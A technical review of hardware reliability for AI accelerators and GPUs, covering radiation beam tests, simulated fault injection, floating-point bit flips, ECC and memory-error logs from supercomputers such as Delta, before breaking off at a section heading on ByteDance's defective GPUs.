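Beam tests of small accelerators show how the error rate depends on the network a chip runs. Coelho and colleagues tested six vision transformers on Google's Coral Edge TPU, a two-watt accelerator that plugs into a host computer. Vision transformers divide an image into patches and compare them using units called attention heads. Only the accelerator was in the beam, and a Raspberry Pi outside the beam compared every output with a known correct one.

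The largest standard model, with 16 attention heads, had 5.3 times the silent error rate of a smaller one with eight. Doubling the internal size of a single attention head made almost no difference, so Coelho and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to the number of heads. The number of heads can't be the whole explanation, because three eight-head models of a different design had error rates close to that of the 16-head model.

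Few silent errors changed the network's classification of the image. To find out which did, Coelho and colleagues irradiated parts of the network separately, saved the corrupted outputs and inserted them into the complete model. Transformer layers produced the most errors, but these rarely changed the classification. Errors in the first step, which converts the image into patches, changed it in about 15% of cases in the smaller model and 20% in the larger one. This step runs only once and needs little computation, so running it twice as a check would add almost nothing to the total computation.

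The Coral seldom crashed, whereas crashes were the main problem in a proton test of the open-source accelerator Tensil. In *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator*, Memon, Graczyk and colleagues (2026) ran Tensil on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits users define by loading a configuration into its memory. The same chip contained a processor running Linux. Under protons of 20 to 58 MeV, the workload stopped seven times. Two stops required only restarting the program, four required a reboot or reset, and one ended after the team turned off the beam and cycled the power.

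Two other events produced wrong answers without stopping the program. In the longer one, the accelerator classified 61 images correctly and then labelled the next 39 "bird", although the test contained no birds. Outputs kept arriving every 23 to 24 milliseconds, the program kept running and the system log showed no related error, so a monitor that checked only whether the system was running would have missed all 39 errors. The wrong answers ended only when the scheduled reload of the accelerator began.

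All nine events occurred with a wide beam that also covered the board's main memory, which had no ECC. A narrower beam aimed at the chip caused none. This suggests that the memory was involved, and Memon and colleagues cite a neutron test by Badia and colleagues in which a Jetson board's output errors persisted when its main memory was in the beam. But the team made every wide-beam run after the narrow ones, when the board had already absorbed more dose, which could also explain the events. The statistical support is also weak. The probability of such a pattern arising by chance ranges from 1.6% to 46%, depending on how one interprets the test's incomplete records.

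### Why the ratio of crashes to silent errors varies

The Coral and Tensil results differ partly because the beam hit different parts of each system. The Coral's driver software ran on a computer outside the beam, while the Tensil test exposed the processor running Linux and sometimes the memory. In the 2025 tests of three Linux boards, Memon and colleagues used system logs to trace 133 operating system failures. On the most modern board, about 90% of the failures involved the path to the storage chip. A small supporting component can therefore determine how often an AI system crashes, even if its accelerator is robust.

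The results depend just as much on how an error is defined. Agiakatsikas and colleagues irradiated another FPGA with neutrons while it ran an image-recognition network 5,985 times. According to Memon and colleagues' summary, 2,964 runs were correct, 2,886 gave slightly wrong numbers but the right class, 46 gave the wrong class, and 89 crashed. Silent errors outnumbered crashes by 33 to one if every wrong number counts as an error, but crashes were nearly twice as common if only wrong classes count. The Tensil test recorded only the class, so it may have missed many smaller errors.

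Error-correcting codes (ECC) in memory turn some silent errors into stops, which again changes the ratio between the two. *Uncovering the Limits of ECCs in Vision Transformers* (Ahmadilivani, Roots and colleagues, 2026) cites neutron tests in which ECC on GPUs reduced silent errors without eliminating them and sometimes increased the number of detected errors. *Characterizing Deep Neural Networks Neutrons-Induced Error Model* (Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues, 2022) reports from neutron tests of NVIDIA's K40 and V100 GPUs that one particle can corrupt many output values at once. A simulation that flips one bit in one value would miss this pattern. To catch errors that ECC cannot, radiation-tolerant designs such as the Trikarenos chip run several cores in lockstep and compare their outputs.

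### What beam tests cannot measure

Beam tests usually start with healthy chips and last hours or days, so they provide no information about electromigration, cracked solder or years of threshold drift. A sample of a few chips is also unlikely to include a rare manufacturing defect, and adding the beam-test FIT rate to the rate from an operating life test still leaves out such defects.

Finding where an error began in a commercial chip is also difficult. In a 2024 talk, *Radiation Experiments on AI accelerators*, Rech said that faults in memory are simple and can be protected against, while faults in the logic of complex chips remain largely unknown. Engineers can read a memory back and count the flipped bits, but with a logic fault they usually see only the wrong result, after the error has passed through circuits whose design the manufacturer keeps secret.

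Open designs could help, since researchers can add their own sensors and checks to the circuit. Memon and colleagues chose Tensil partly for this reason but tested it unmodified to establish a baseline. They narrowed the cause of the 39 "bird" answers to several candidates, including a corrupted constant in memory, a stuck accumulator and skipped network layers, but could not determine which was responsible.

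## Simulated faults, from the logic gate to the model's output

In simulated fault injection, engineers run a program once without a fault, run it again with a fault they chose, and compare the two outputs. They know exactly where the fault began, which a beam test rarely reveals. They can inject faults at four levels of detail, from single logic gates to the numbers inside a neural network. The faster levels leave out more of the hardware, which can change the result several-fold.

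### Four levels of detail

A gate netlist lists every logic gate in a chip and the wires between them. A register-transfer design describes what the chip's registers store at each clock tick and how each new value follows from the old ones, but not individual gates. At the instruction level, a tool alters a register while a program runs on a real GPU. At the tensor level, researchers flip bits in the arrays of numbers that hold the network's weights and intermediate results, called tensors, without modelling the chip.

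Simulating hardware in detail is slow. In *ENFOR-SA*, Tonetto, Traiola and colleagues (2026) simulated the first layer of the image-recognition network ResNet50 on a systolic array of 8 × 8 multipliers. This took 76 minutes with a register-transfer model of the whole chip and six seconds with a model of the array alone. To test whole networks, they used the register-transfer model only for the small part of the calculation that contained the fault and ran the rest in ordinary software. This was only 6% slower on average than tensor-level injection.

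Across ten image-recognition networks, tensor-level faults changed the classification in 2.98% of cases on average, compared with 0.55% for register-transfer faults. Many faults in the hardware don't affect the output, for example when the chip multiplies a corrupted weight by zero. The tensor-level method overestimated the rate by a factor ranging from 1.6 for GoogLeNet to 11 for DeiT-T, so no single correction factor would fix its results.

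Tensor-level injection also misses some failures. *RTL Fault Injection of a Deployed Graph Neural Network Trigger* (2026) cites a survey which found that faults injected in software cannot reveal certain failures in a program's flow of execution. In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026), Chai, Liu and colleagues flipped register bits in an NVIDIA A100 while it ran six small language models. More than 90% of the crashes had causes such as invalid addresses or registers, which tensor-level injection misses because tensors contain neither.

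### The stuck-at model

A stuck-at fault holds one wire permanently at 0 or 1. A wire stuck at 0 does no harm when its correct value is 0. Engineers simulate a transient fault by flipping a bit for a single clock cycle.

The stuck-at model is crude, since many real defects merely delay a signal, and only at certain voltages or temperatures. Tung and colleagues use it because commercial simulators generally don't support more accurate models. They argue that errors from most other local defects would spread through the same logic and look similar at the output. This argument is reasonable, but it covers only what the errors look like, not how often they occur. A wire stuck at 0 is wrong about half the time if its correct value is equally often 0 and 1, while a slightly slow wire might be wrong once in a million operations.

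*ReaLM* (2025) covers only transient errors in computation, on the grounds that permanent ones are relatively easy to detect. But some defective GPUs pass factory tests and then miscalculate in service, which is a good reason to doubt that.

### One flipped bit in a floating-point number

As the GPUHammer attack showed, the damage from a flipped bit depends on its position. A 32-bit floating-point number has one sign bit *s*, eight exponent bits *e* and 23 mantissa bits *m*, which represent

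(−1)^s × 1.m × 2^(e−127)

The number 0.2 is 1.6 × 2⁻³, so its exponent field contains 124, or 01111100 in binary. Flipping one bit of 0.2 gives:

| Bit flipped | Result |
|---|---|
| Lowest mantissa bit (bit 0) | 0.19999999 |
| Highest mantissa bit (bit 22) | 0.1375 |
| Lowest exponent bit (bit 23) | 0.4 |
| Highest exponent bit (bit 30) | 6.8 × 10³⁷ |
| Sign bit (bit 31) | −0.2 |

The flip in bit 30 comes from the experiments of Chai and colleagues, where the huge number spread through later calculations and corrupted the output. Flipping this bit affects other numbers differently. The exponent field of 1.5 is 01111111, so the flip turns it into all ones, the code for infinity or NaN ("not a number", the result of operations such as 0 ÷ 0). The exponent field of 3 starts with a 1, so the flip shrinks the number almost to zero.

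Flips in bit 30 caused silent errors in up to 24.2% of runs, while flips in the low-order bits that Chai and colleagues tested (0 to 12) caused them in less than 1%. Those low-order flips still crashed the program about 17% of the time. Registers also hold memory addresses, where a low-order bit matters as much as any other.

### The NVIDIA and Duke campaign

Tung and colleagues, at NVIDIA and Duke University, injected stuck-at faults into the netlist of a production-class data-centre GPU, reduced to two processor blocks. They ran 63 micro-benchmarks, each exercising one operation, such as addition or matrix multiplication, with one number format and one method of generating inputs. The campaign took more than three million simulator-hours and produced about 25,000 silent corruptions and 28,000 detected errors or hangs, so nearly half of the faults that had any effect went unreported.

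The silent corruptions contained about 600 million wrong values. Of these, 50.68% were zeros, 48.31% were other valid numbers, and 1.01% were NaN or infinity.

Zeros are common because a fault in the control logic can cancel an operation or send its result to the wrong address. The output memory then keeps its initial contents, which were zeros in these benchmarks. In a program that reuses memory, the same fault would presumably leave old results behind, which would be harder to spot.

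NaN and infinity are rare because they require every exponent bit to be 1. The value 1.5 is one bit flip away from this, 0.2 is three flips away, and 3 is seven flips away. Exponent bits also flipped less often than mantissa bits, which Tung and colleagues attribute to the simpler logic that handles exponents.

In each type of hardware unit, single-bit flips made up less than 40% of the wrong values that were neither zero nor special, but Alibaba had found that 72–98% of flips in ordinary processors affected a single bit. A single fault can flip several bits through carries in addition, for example. If a fault changes an input from 0000 to 0001, adding it to 0111 gives 1000 instead of 0111, so all four output bits are wrong.

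Faults in the control logic often corrupted 20–75% of a processor block's output, because this logic schedules work for the whole block. Faults in the arithmetic units usually corrupted less, but these units occupy most of the area, so they contain most of the faults. The errors also formed regular patterns in memory, such as an error in every eighth or sixteenth value, because GPUs run threads in groups of 32 and several threads in a group can depend on the same faulty circuit.

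Tung and colleagues conclude that checking only for NaN and infinity may catch only a small subset of silent corruptions. However, the 1.01% is a share of wrong values, not of faults. The average silent corruption made about 24,000 values wrong, and a single NaN among them could reveal the fault, so the share of faults caught may be well above 1%. Such a check would still miss any fault that only zeroes outputs or flips low-order bits, unless a later calculation turned the error into a NaN.

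### Sensitive parts of systolic arrays

In a systolic array, the wide registers that sum many products are the most vulnerable. Jonckers, Vinck and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults*, injected single bit flips into a register-transfer model of an 8-bit array. For a simple three-layer network that reads handwritten digits, flips in the 32-bit accumulators changed the classification in up to 25% of cases, while flips in the 8-bit registers had little effect. Accumulators can hold much larger numbers, so a flip can cause a larger error, and they also hold their values for longer.

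The network matters just as much. With LeNet, a more redundant design, the worst figure for the same digits was about 2.5%. It rose to 30% when LeNet classified colour photographs, which Jonckers and colleagues attribute mainly to the network's lower accuracy on that task (70.8%, against 98.6% for digits). A small error is enough to change a low-confidence answer, and a less accurate network tends to give more of them. But the images and the network's input layer also changed, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of accuracy.

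These percentages are much higher than the 0.55% that Tonetto and colleagues measured, also with transient flips at the register-transfer level. Jonckers and colleagues' figures describe the worst group of registers in very small networks, whereas Tonetto and colleagues averaged over many signals in larger ones. Tonetto and colleagues also found that faults in the top rows of the array do the most damage. One control bit makes each unit replace its running total with that of the unit above, so if a fault sets this bit during a calculation, the error travels down the column.

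In block floating point, a format used in some newer accelerators, a group of numbers shares one exponent, so a single bit flip in that exponent rescales the whole group. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *From Characterization to Microarchitecture*, found that the highest mantissa bits in the arithmetic units were also more sensitive than in ordinary floating point, so protecting only the exponents would not be enough.

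### Language models answering questions

*Not All Errors Are Equal* (Huang, Di and Li, 2026) injected tensor-level faults into three language models with roughly 4 to 9 billion parameters. A single random bit flip usually had little effect. On a set of yes/no questions, average accuracy fell from 83.7% to 79.5% when the flip hit the calculation of the first output token, which contained the answer. Flips during later tokens had no measurable effect on this test, but they slightly reduced accuracy in mathematics and programming, where the answers are longer.

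The models used 16-bit floating point (FP16), in which bit 14 is the highest exponent bit. With that bit flipped, Microsoft's Phi model answered 62.8% of the yes/no questions correctly, compared with at least 80.5% for any other bit. (One position scored 92.9%, well above the 84% of the fault-free model, which suggests noise or a misprint.)

The last three or four layers were the most sensitive, because few calculations remained after them to dampen the error. Within the last layer, the weakest part was a matrix multiplication that compresses a long list of numbers into a shorter one. A flip there cut Phi's accuracy to 76.8%.

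Chai and colleagues also found the output stage highly vulnerable. In the smallest Qwen3 model, more than 18% of the errors that reached the final word-scoring step changed the output, compared with generally less than 2% for normalisation steps. But they found an error rate of nearly 30% in the first layer of a Llama 3.2 model, whereas Huang and colleagues found early layers robust.

The fault models probably explain much of this difference. Huang and colleagues flipped the bit at a fixed position in a single number and counted wrong answers. Chai and colleagues flipped random register bits, including bits in addresses. An address error can corrupt data that the original calculation never used. Chai and colleagues also counted any change in the generated text as an error, even if the meaning stayed the same. *From Token Changes to Task Failures* (2026) criticises earlier language-model studies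 for not measuring how many of the changes are harmful.

Average results can also obscure rare but severe failures. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) ran 500 trials on a small language model, flipping a random 0.03% of its weight bits in each. Most of the resulting models worked almost normally, but 26 (5.2%) became nearly useless. In representative cases, the paper traced the collapse to individual bits that could cause it alone.

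### Language models in training

A permanent fault during training can corrupt the weights repeatedly. In *LLM-PRISM*, Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026) simulated stuck-at faults in the register-transfer design of NVIDIA's H100 and recorded more than 6,000 error patterns. They then replayed the silent ones at the tensor level while training two small GPT-2 models on 16 GPUs, one of which was treated as faulty. They completed 7,664 training runs in three number formats.

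The table gives the results for the smaller model. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Format | Perplexity within 1% of normal | Perplexity changed by more than 1% | Training crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 72.3% | 11.0% | 16.7% |
| bfloat16 | 66.8% | 6.3% | 26.9% |
| FP8 | 57.6% | 0.5% | 41.9% |

Tyagi and colleagues rank FP8 as the most resilient format and FP16 as the least, because perplexity varied least among the FP8 runs that finished. Huang and colleagues rank FP16 above bfloat16. The two findings are consistent if crashes count as failures, since FP16 then has the most unharmed runs. Bfloat16 has eight exponent bits and FP16 has five. Flipping the highest exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies a bfloat16 number by 2¹²⁸ but an FP16 number by only 2¹⁶. Bfloat16 errors are therefore probably more likely to end in a crash, and FP16 errors in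 a damaged model.

These runs also tested the standard NaN check, which skips a training update when the loss (the measure of error that training tries to reduce) becomes NaN or infinite. The loss did so in 14.6% of runs with the smaller FP16 model. The check is more useful than one might expect from the 1.01% reported by Tung and colleagues, because errors that start as ordinary numbers can grow into NaN later. It turned many crashes into brief disturbances, but some FP16 runs still finished with very high perplexity, and some models with nearly normal perplexity did worse on language tests.

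Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, simulated faults at the instruction level by flipping bits in the inputs to matrix multiplications on a single GPU. In bfloat16, only flips in exponent bits measurably affected the loss. The loss also rose with the frequency of faults. After 1,000 training steps, it was 4.30 without faults, 4.33 with faults in 1% of steps, 4.77 with faults in 10% and 7.38 with faults in every step. Tyagi and colleagues similarly found no change in perplexity when faults occurred in 1% of steps or fewer.

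The two teams disagree about which part of training is most vulnerable. A training step has a forward pass, which makes predictions, and a backward pass, which calculates gradients that indicate how to adjust the weights. Altenbernd and colleagues found that almost all lasting damage came from faults in the backward pass. Tyagi and colleagues found that errors in the forward pass were also dangerous, while errors in the weight gradients did little harm. They averaged those gradients across 16 GPUs, which diluted the error from the faulty one. Training on a single GPU lacks this protection. In the forward pass, Tyagi and colleagues replayed error patterns that could cover many neighbouring values, whereas Altenbernd and colleagues flipped one chosen bit at a time.

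Neither experiment fully reproduces the errors that Tung and colleagues observed. Altenbernd and colleagues flipped bits, which does not imitate a control fault that zeroes large parts of the output. Tyagi and colleagues gave extra weight to single-bit flips, although they were a minority in the gate-level campaign.

### Why injection cannot give a failure rate

Fault injection cannot measure how often faults occur, because the researcher decides how many to inject. Altenbernd and colleagues describe their injection rates as stress tests, higher than any reported from large training systems. The share of faults that cause silent errors also depends on which faults the researchers include. Before simulating, Tung and colleagues removed faults that a benchmark could not reach. In one representative case, this reduced the number of candidates from 6,925 to 1,507.

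Comparing injected fault rates with rates reported for real devices can make chips look far less reliable than they are. Zhang and colleagues define fault rate as faults per inference divided by the number of bits in the system. All the language models they tested failed completely above 10⁻⁸. They conclude that chips need extra protection because, according to a source they cite, silent-fault rates in modern devices routinely exceed 10⁻⁷. But by their definition, a rate of 10⁻⁷ in a processor with 100 million bits would mean ten faults in every inference. No working chip fails that often, so the cited rate almost certainly measures something else.

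## Memory errors and their correction in supercomputer logs

The logs of large computers show how often memory errors occur in service, because error-correcting codes (ECC) detect and report many of them. Errors that the codes miss do not appear in the logs.

### How ECC corrects one flipped bit and detects two

The simplest protection is a parity bit, an extra bit that makes the number of ones in a group of bits even. If one bit in the group flips, the number becomes odd, which reveals the error but not its position. A Hamming code finds the position by checking several overlapping groups.

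To store the data bits 1011, a small Hamming code puts them in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7 and adds check bits in positions 1, 2 and 4. An eighth bit makes the total number of ones even. The stored word is 01100110, and every check passes until a bit flips:

| Check | Positions covered | Bit 6 flips | Bits 3 and 6 flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 3, 5, 7 | passes | fails |
| 2 | 2, 3, 6, 7 | fails | passes |
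| 4 | 4, 5, 6, 7 | fails | fails |
| Overall | 1 to 8 | fails | passes |

When bit 6 flips, checks 2 and 4 fail. Their numbers add up to 6, the position of the wrong bit, so the memory controller flips it back. When bits 3 and 6 both flip, checks 1 and 4 fail, and their numbers add up to 5, the position of a correct bit. The overall check prevents a false repair. A single flip would have made the total number of 1s odd, but two flips leave it even, so the controller reports an error it cannot correct.

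The code can fail when three bits flip. If bits 3, 5 and 6 flip, checks 1, 2 and 4 pass and only the overall check fails. The controller then treats the eighth bit as the error and delivers data with three of the four bits wrong.

Larger words need proportionally fewer check bits. For 64 data bits, seven checks produce 128 patterns of passes and failures, enough to identify an error in any of the 71 positions or show that there is none, while six checks would produce only 64. Adding the overall check gives the usual 8 check bits per 64 data bits, or 12.5% extra storage. Micron lists the same ratio for an enhanced second-generation high-bandwidth memory, whose channels each have 128 data lines and 16 lines that can carry check bits.

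### Codes inside the memory and retries on the links

The third generation of high-bandwidth memory, used in the H100, adds an error-correcting code inside the memory dies. According to *RangeGuard* (2026), this code corrects many errors before they reach the GPU, whereas the second generation passes on all its raw errors. The code treats 16 bits as one symbol and can repair a symbol however many of its bits are wrong, which helps against defects that damage several bits at once. Some faults corrupt 32 bits, which is more than the code can repair. The code also corrects data before they leave the part of the die that stores them, so it presumably cannot repair damage that occurs later, in the vertical wires that connect the stacked dies.

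Synopsys' *What Designers Need to Know About HBM3* explains that HBM3 memory signals with each read whether the data had no errors, one corrected error, several corrected errors or uncorrected errors. The memory can also check its contents in the background during refreshes. This scrubbing repairs single bit flips before a second flip occurs in the same data.

Links between GPUs can use a simpler method, because the sender still has a copy of the data. NVLink, NVIDIA's connection between GPUs, protects its packets with a checksum (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025, *Story of Two GPUs*). If the receiver calculates a different checksum, the link resends the data from the last good packet.

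### From an uncorrectable error to a spare row

When ECC detects two flipped bits in the memory of an A100 or H100, the NVIDIA driver ends the program that encountered the error to keep the wrong data from spreading. NVIDIA calls this containment and introduced it with the A100's generation. On older GPUs, an uncorrectable error affected every running program, according to NVIDIA's *Error Containment*. On newer ones, the other programs usually continue, although a few errors still escape containment.

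The driver then retires the page, a block of addresses that software allocates as a unit, so that no new program receives the faulty memory. The GPU can keep working. At the next reset, the hardware replaces the faulty row of memory cells with a spare and the page becomes usable again, according to NVIDIA's *Response to Uncorrectable Contained ECC Errors*. This replacement, called row remapping, is permanent. NVIDIA's *Row Remapping* gives a limit of 512 replacements per GPU, while older GPUs could retire at most 64 pages and could not return them to use.

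According to the log of Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois, one of the four H100s in a node reported a double-bit error at 02:08 on 6 November 2024. A job that had been running on the node for almost 23 hours failed 11 seconds later. The node then had to finish its other work and reset before the affected memory row could be replaced, and it accepted no new jobs until 21:39, more than 19 hours after the error.

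Most recoveries took much less than 19 hours. Cui and colleagues report an average of 2.2 hours for H100 nodes and 0.9 hours for A100 nodes. A contained error leaves the GPU usable, so an operator can postpone the reset to a convenient time. The 19 hours therefore partly reflect how the site handled the repair.

Five days later, the same node had another contained error and was back in service after a two-minute reboot. Cui and colleagues describe this as a memory error too, but the log message refers to a processor block. NVIDIA's guide to its error codes, *Xid Errors*, lists memory errors as only one possible cause of that code. A user on NVIDIA's developer forum reported the same message from six H200 GPUs whose memory error counters were all zero. This is a single unconfirmed report, but it leaves the cause of the second incident uncertain.

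### What the Delta study found

Cui and colleagues analysed 11.7 million GPU-hours from 1,056 GPUs. The memory errors they class as "uncorrectable" include repeated single-bit errors at the same address. ECC can correct each of these errors, but the repetition suggests a damaged cell, so the driver replaces the row.

| | A100 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 448 | 608 |
| Days observed | 895 | 146 |
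| GPU-hours | 9.6 million | 2.1 million |
| Memory per GPU | 40 GB | 96 GB |
| Double-bit errors | 1 | 17 |
| Repeated single-bit errors | 33 | 7 |
| All uncorrectable memory errors | 34 | 24 |
| Mean time between errors, per GPU | 283,000 hours | 89,000 hours |
| Mean time between errors, per gigabyte | 11.3 million hours | 8.5 million hours |

Uncorrectable errors were 3.2 times as frequent per H100 as per A100. Cui and colleagues attribute this mainly to the H100's memory capacity, which is 2.4 times that of the A100. They suggest that lower signalling voltages and hotter memory stacks may also contribute.

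The counts are small. If the errors were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio per GPU would be about 1.9 to 5.4, so the H100s on Delta very probably had more errors. The ratio per gigabyte is only 1.3, with an interval from 0.8 to 2.2, which is compatible with no difference. Errors tend to recur on the same GPUs, so the true uncertainty is larger.

Another problem is that the A100 data cover two and a half years, but the H100 data cover less than five months, beginning soon after Delta's H100s entered service. Some of the H100 errors may be early failures that would become rarer as staff replaced weak GPUs. Two of the 608 H100s needed replacement because of memory errors and failed row replacements.

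The whole increase came from double-bit errors, which rose from 0.1 per million GPU-hours on the A100 to 8 on the H100. Repeated single-bit errors were about equally frequent on both models, at 3.4 per million GPU-hours on the A100 and 3.3 on the H100. A few defective GPUs could explain the rise in double-bit errors. The on-die code may have hidden many single-bit errors on the H100, but that would not explain the rise.

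Meta's Llama 3 run suggests that Delta's ratio may not apply to H100s in general. *RangeGuard* notes that Meta attributed 72 of the interruptions to high-bandwidth memory, or one every 18 hours. That is one per 295,000 GPU-hours, close to the rate of Delta's A100s and less than a third of the rate of its H100s. The comparison is rough, because Meta counted stopped jobs and Delta's count includes repeated single-bit errors. But Delta's 17 double-bit errors alone occurred at more than twice Meta's rate.

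Other parts of the H100 had fewer errors than those of the A100. The GPU system processor, a small co-processor that handles tasks for the driver, produced 3,857 errors on the A100s and three on the H100s. NVLink errors fell from 1,922 to none. Cui and colleagues credit newer drivers and tighter integration, since each of Delta's H100s shares a module with its host processor. They also say that the logging of NVLink errors may have changed. Ten A100s and no H100s lost contact with their host, but this difference could be chance, because at the A100's rate only about two cases would be expected among the H100s.

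Error totals from such logs are a poor measure of hardware reliability, because many of the errors may come from software. Faults in the memory management unit, which translates a program's addresses into physical ones, made up 60% of the logged A100 errors and 95% of the H100 errors. NVIDIA says these faults are typically caused by application bugs.

They also affect the study's estimate of availability. Cui and colleagues calculate that a node was available 99.3–99.4% of the time, and that a month-long job on 608 H100s would need 5% more GPUs as spares. This assumes that every logged error takes a node out of service. Their total of 5,700 lost node-hours, out of roughly 2.8 million, implies an availability of about 99.8%, so such a job would probably need fewer spares.

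### Eight failed repairs and 92% mitigation

Row replacement failed for eight of the 24 uncorrectable errors on the H100s. Yet Cui and colleagues report that the recovery mechanisms mitigated 92% of these errors. The two figures are consistent because they count an error as mitigated if the GPU remained usable, even if it could not replace the row. The percentages they give for each outcome correspond to these counts:

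| Outcome | Errors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Row marked for replacement, GPU usable | 14 | 59% |
| Row replacement failed, but error contained and GPU usable | 8 | 33% |
| Error not contained, GPU needed a reset | 2 | 8% |

The 92% mitigation rate applies to GPUs, not jobs. Cui and colleagues found that all five H100 jobs that encountered a double-bit error failed, as did all five that encountered a contained error. The mitigation rate is also based on only 24 errors, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 73% to 99%.

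The H100 logs contain 19 uncontained errors, compared with two in the table. Some of the 19 may not have come from memory, since NVIDIA's error code for them covers several causes, and others may be repeated reports of the same fault.

Damage concentrated in one spot is a likelier explanation for the failed replacements than a general shortage of spare rows. Cui and colleagues conclude that the GPUs ran out of spares, and argue that a limit of 512 replacements is too low for the H100's larger memory, but 24 errors across 608 GPUs could hardly have exhausted 512 replacements on any of them. According to NVIDIA's *RMA Policy*, which defines when a customer may return a GPU, replacement also fails when a single bank, a block of rows with its own spares, has already used eight spares, or when an already replaced row fails again. More spares elsewhere in the memory would not prevent either failure.

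NVIDIA has since added a repair suited to such damage. According to NVIDIA's *RAS Repair*, some Blackwell GPUs replace the whole memory channel with a spare, if they have one, after a third uncorrectable error in the same bank. The replacement takes effect after a reboot.

### How bursts distort the averages

A larger study, *Understanding the Landscape of Ampere GPU Memory Errors* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), shows how much the result depends on what one counts. It uses ECC records from Delta and two bigger supercomputers, Polaris and Perlmutter, covering 67.8 million device-hours on 10,693 GPUs. All are A100s except for 400 A40s on Delta, which use a different type of memory.

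Zhu and colleagues distinguish errors from error events. Each GPU keeps a running count of its errors, and an event is any increase between two readings of that count, whether by one error or by thousands. The rates per million GPU-hours below follow from their totals:

| Double-bit errors | Delta | Polaris | Perlmutter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours | 7.3 million | 14.7 million | 45.8 million |
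| Errors | 9 | 39,837 | 17,926 |
| Error events | 2 | 44 | 77 |
| Errors per million GPU-hours | 1.2 | 2,700 | 390 |
| Events per million GPU-hours | 0.3 | 3.0 | 1.7 |

Polaris looks more than 2,000 times worse than Delta when errors are counted, but 11 times worse when events are counted, though the second figure is based on only two events on Delta. Events are a better measure of lost work because a program stops at the first double-bit error, regardless of how many follow.

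A single day accounts for most of the difference. On 26 October 2023, Polaris logged 39,144 double-bit errors, or 98% of its total. Without that day, its error rate would be about 47 per million GPU-hours, well below Perlmutter's. (The paper also reports more than 1,000 double-bit errors on 4.55% of days on Polaris and 9.32% on Perlmutter, but both shares would require more errors than its totals contain.)

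Single-bit errors also come in bursts. Delta logged 112,656 of them on 14 August 2023, about 65% of its total for more than a year. At the peak of such a burst, errors arrived at around 300 a minute for eight hours. A plausible cause is a damaged cell that a program reads repeatedly. If so, the count depends as much on how often the program reads the cell as on the condition of the memory.

Bursts also make the mean time between errors misleading. If errors occurred independently at a constant rate, the standard deviation of the intervals would equal their mean. For double-bit errors on Perlmutter, the mean interval was 110 hours and the standard deviation was 199 hours. For single-bit errors on Delta, the mean was 25 hours and the standard deviation was 68 hours. On Delta, 94% of the intervals between single-bit events were shorter than an hour, but the longest lasted 35 days.

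Operators use the mean interval between errors to decide how often a long job should save a checkpoint, a copy of its state from which it can restart. Zhu and colleagues recommend saving more often during bursts of errors and less often between them. Moving the job off the affected GPU might help more, since few GPUs have errors at any time. Only 35 of Perlmutter's 7,604 GPUs had any double-bit error.

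Of those 35 GPUs, 29 also had single-bit errors, often on the same day, so Zhu and colleagues suggest using single-bit errors as a warning of double-bit errors. The warning would usually be false, because only 8% of the 344 Perlmutter GPUs with single-bit errors also had a double-bit error. Most affected GPUs on Delta had single-bit errors for only one to three weeks, and Zhu and colleagues advise against focusing on GPUs with a history of errors. They may underestimate the effect of repairs, because a GPU could stop reporting errors after it replaces a faulty memory row.

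The study found no strong link between errors and temperature. This does not contradict the life tests, in which heat speeds up wear, because all three machines use liquid cooling and their average GPU temperatures were between 29 and 38 °C. Those temperatures are too low and too similar to show what happens at 85 °C.

### What the logs leave out

Logs of the same machine can differ in which errors they include. On Delta, Cui and colleagues relied on driver messages, which omit individual single-bit errors, while Zhu and colleagues read the GPUs' own counters and found 173,936 single-bit errors. Polaris did not record single-bit errors.

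Different sampling intervals also make the systems' counts of single-bit events hard to compare. Polaris read its counters every four seconds, Delta every minute and Perlmutter every hour. A steady eight-hour burst on one GPU could therefore count as 480 events on Delta but eight on Perlmutter.

Some detected errors never reach the log. Delta's staff recorded 36 node lockups, which can happen before the driver writes its message. Cui notes that the driver's source code is not public, so outsiders cannot verify when it logs an error. On the H100, errors repaired by the on-die error-correcting code do not appear in ordinary driver logs.

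ECC can miss errors with three or more flipped bits, as the small Hamming code above and the GPUThor attack show. *Characterizing and Mitigating Soft Errors in GPU DRAM*, a paper by NVIDIA researchers, uses error patterns from neutron-beam tests to propose and test alternative codes. These reduce the risk of silent corruption by up to five orders of magnitude compared with the usual code.

The largest gap in protection is in the arithmetic, which ECC does not check. If a defective multiplier produces a wrong number, the memory stores it with valid check bits, and every later read passes the ECC check.

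## Chips that silently compute wrong results in training fleets

Operators usually discover that a chip is miscalculating only when its results stop making sense. Cloud companies first described this problem in detail in 2021, in ordinary processors, and it has since turned up in AI accelerators.

### Defective processor cores

In *Cores that don't count*, Google engineers reported that some processor cores, which they called "mercurial", passed their factory tests but occasionally computed wrong results. Often the wrong result was the only symptom, and a small change to the software could make a core much more or less reliable. Meta described a machine that sometimes calculated the size of a file as zero, which caused a database to lose files.

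Google reported a few such cores per several thousand machines, and Meta reported hundreds of such processors across hundreds of thousands of machines. *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives a more precise rate of 3.61 faulty processors per 10,000, based on tests of over a million processors at Alibaba Cloud over 32 months. In one case, engineers spent weeks investigating a storage program that kept reporting corrupted data. The data were fine, but one processor sometimes miscalculated the checksums used to verify them.

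Alibaba tests processors in three rounds before they enter production, and periodically afterwards. The three pre-production rounds caught about 90% of the faulty processors. Of all the faulty processors, 64% passed the first two rounds and failed the third. If a chip first fails in a later test, that is therefore only weak evidence that it was healthy before.

*Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025) reports that defective chips that escape factory tests are at least ten times as common in data centres as published industry targets allow. The blog Computer Architecture Today puts the rate at roughly one processor in 1,000 and notes similar reports for NVIDIA GPUs and for Google's and Meta's own accelerators. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) lists silent corruption among the new failure modes that Meta had to resolve in its fleet of AMD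 MI350X GPUs.

### ByteDance's 23 defective GPUs

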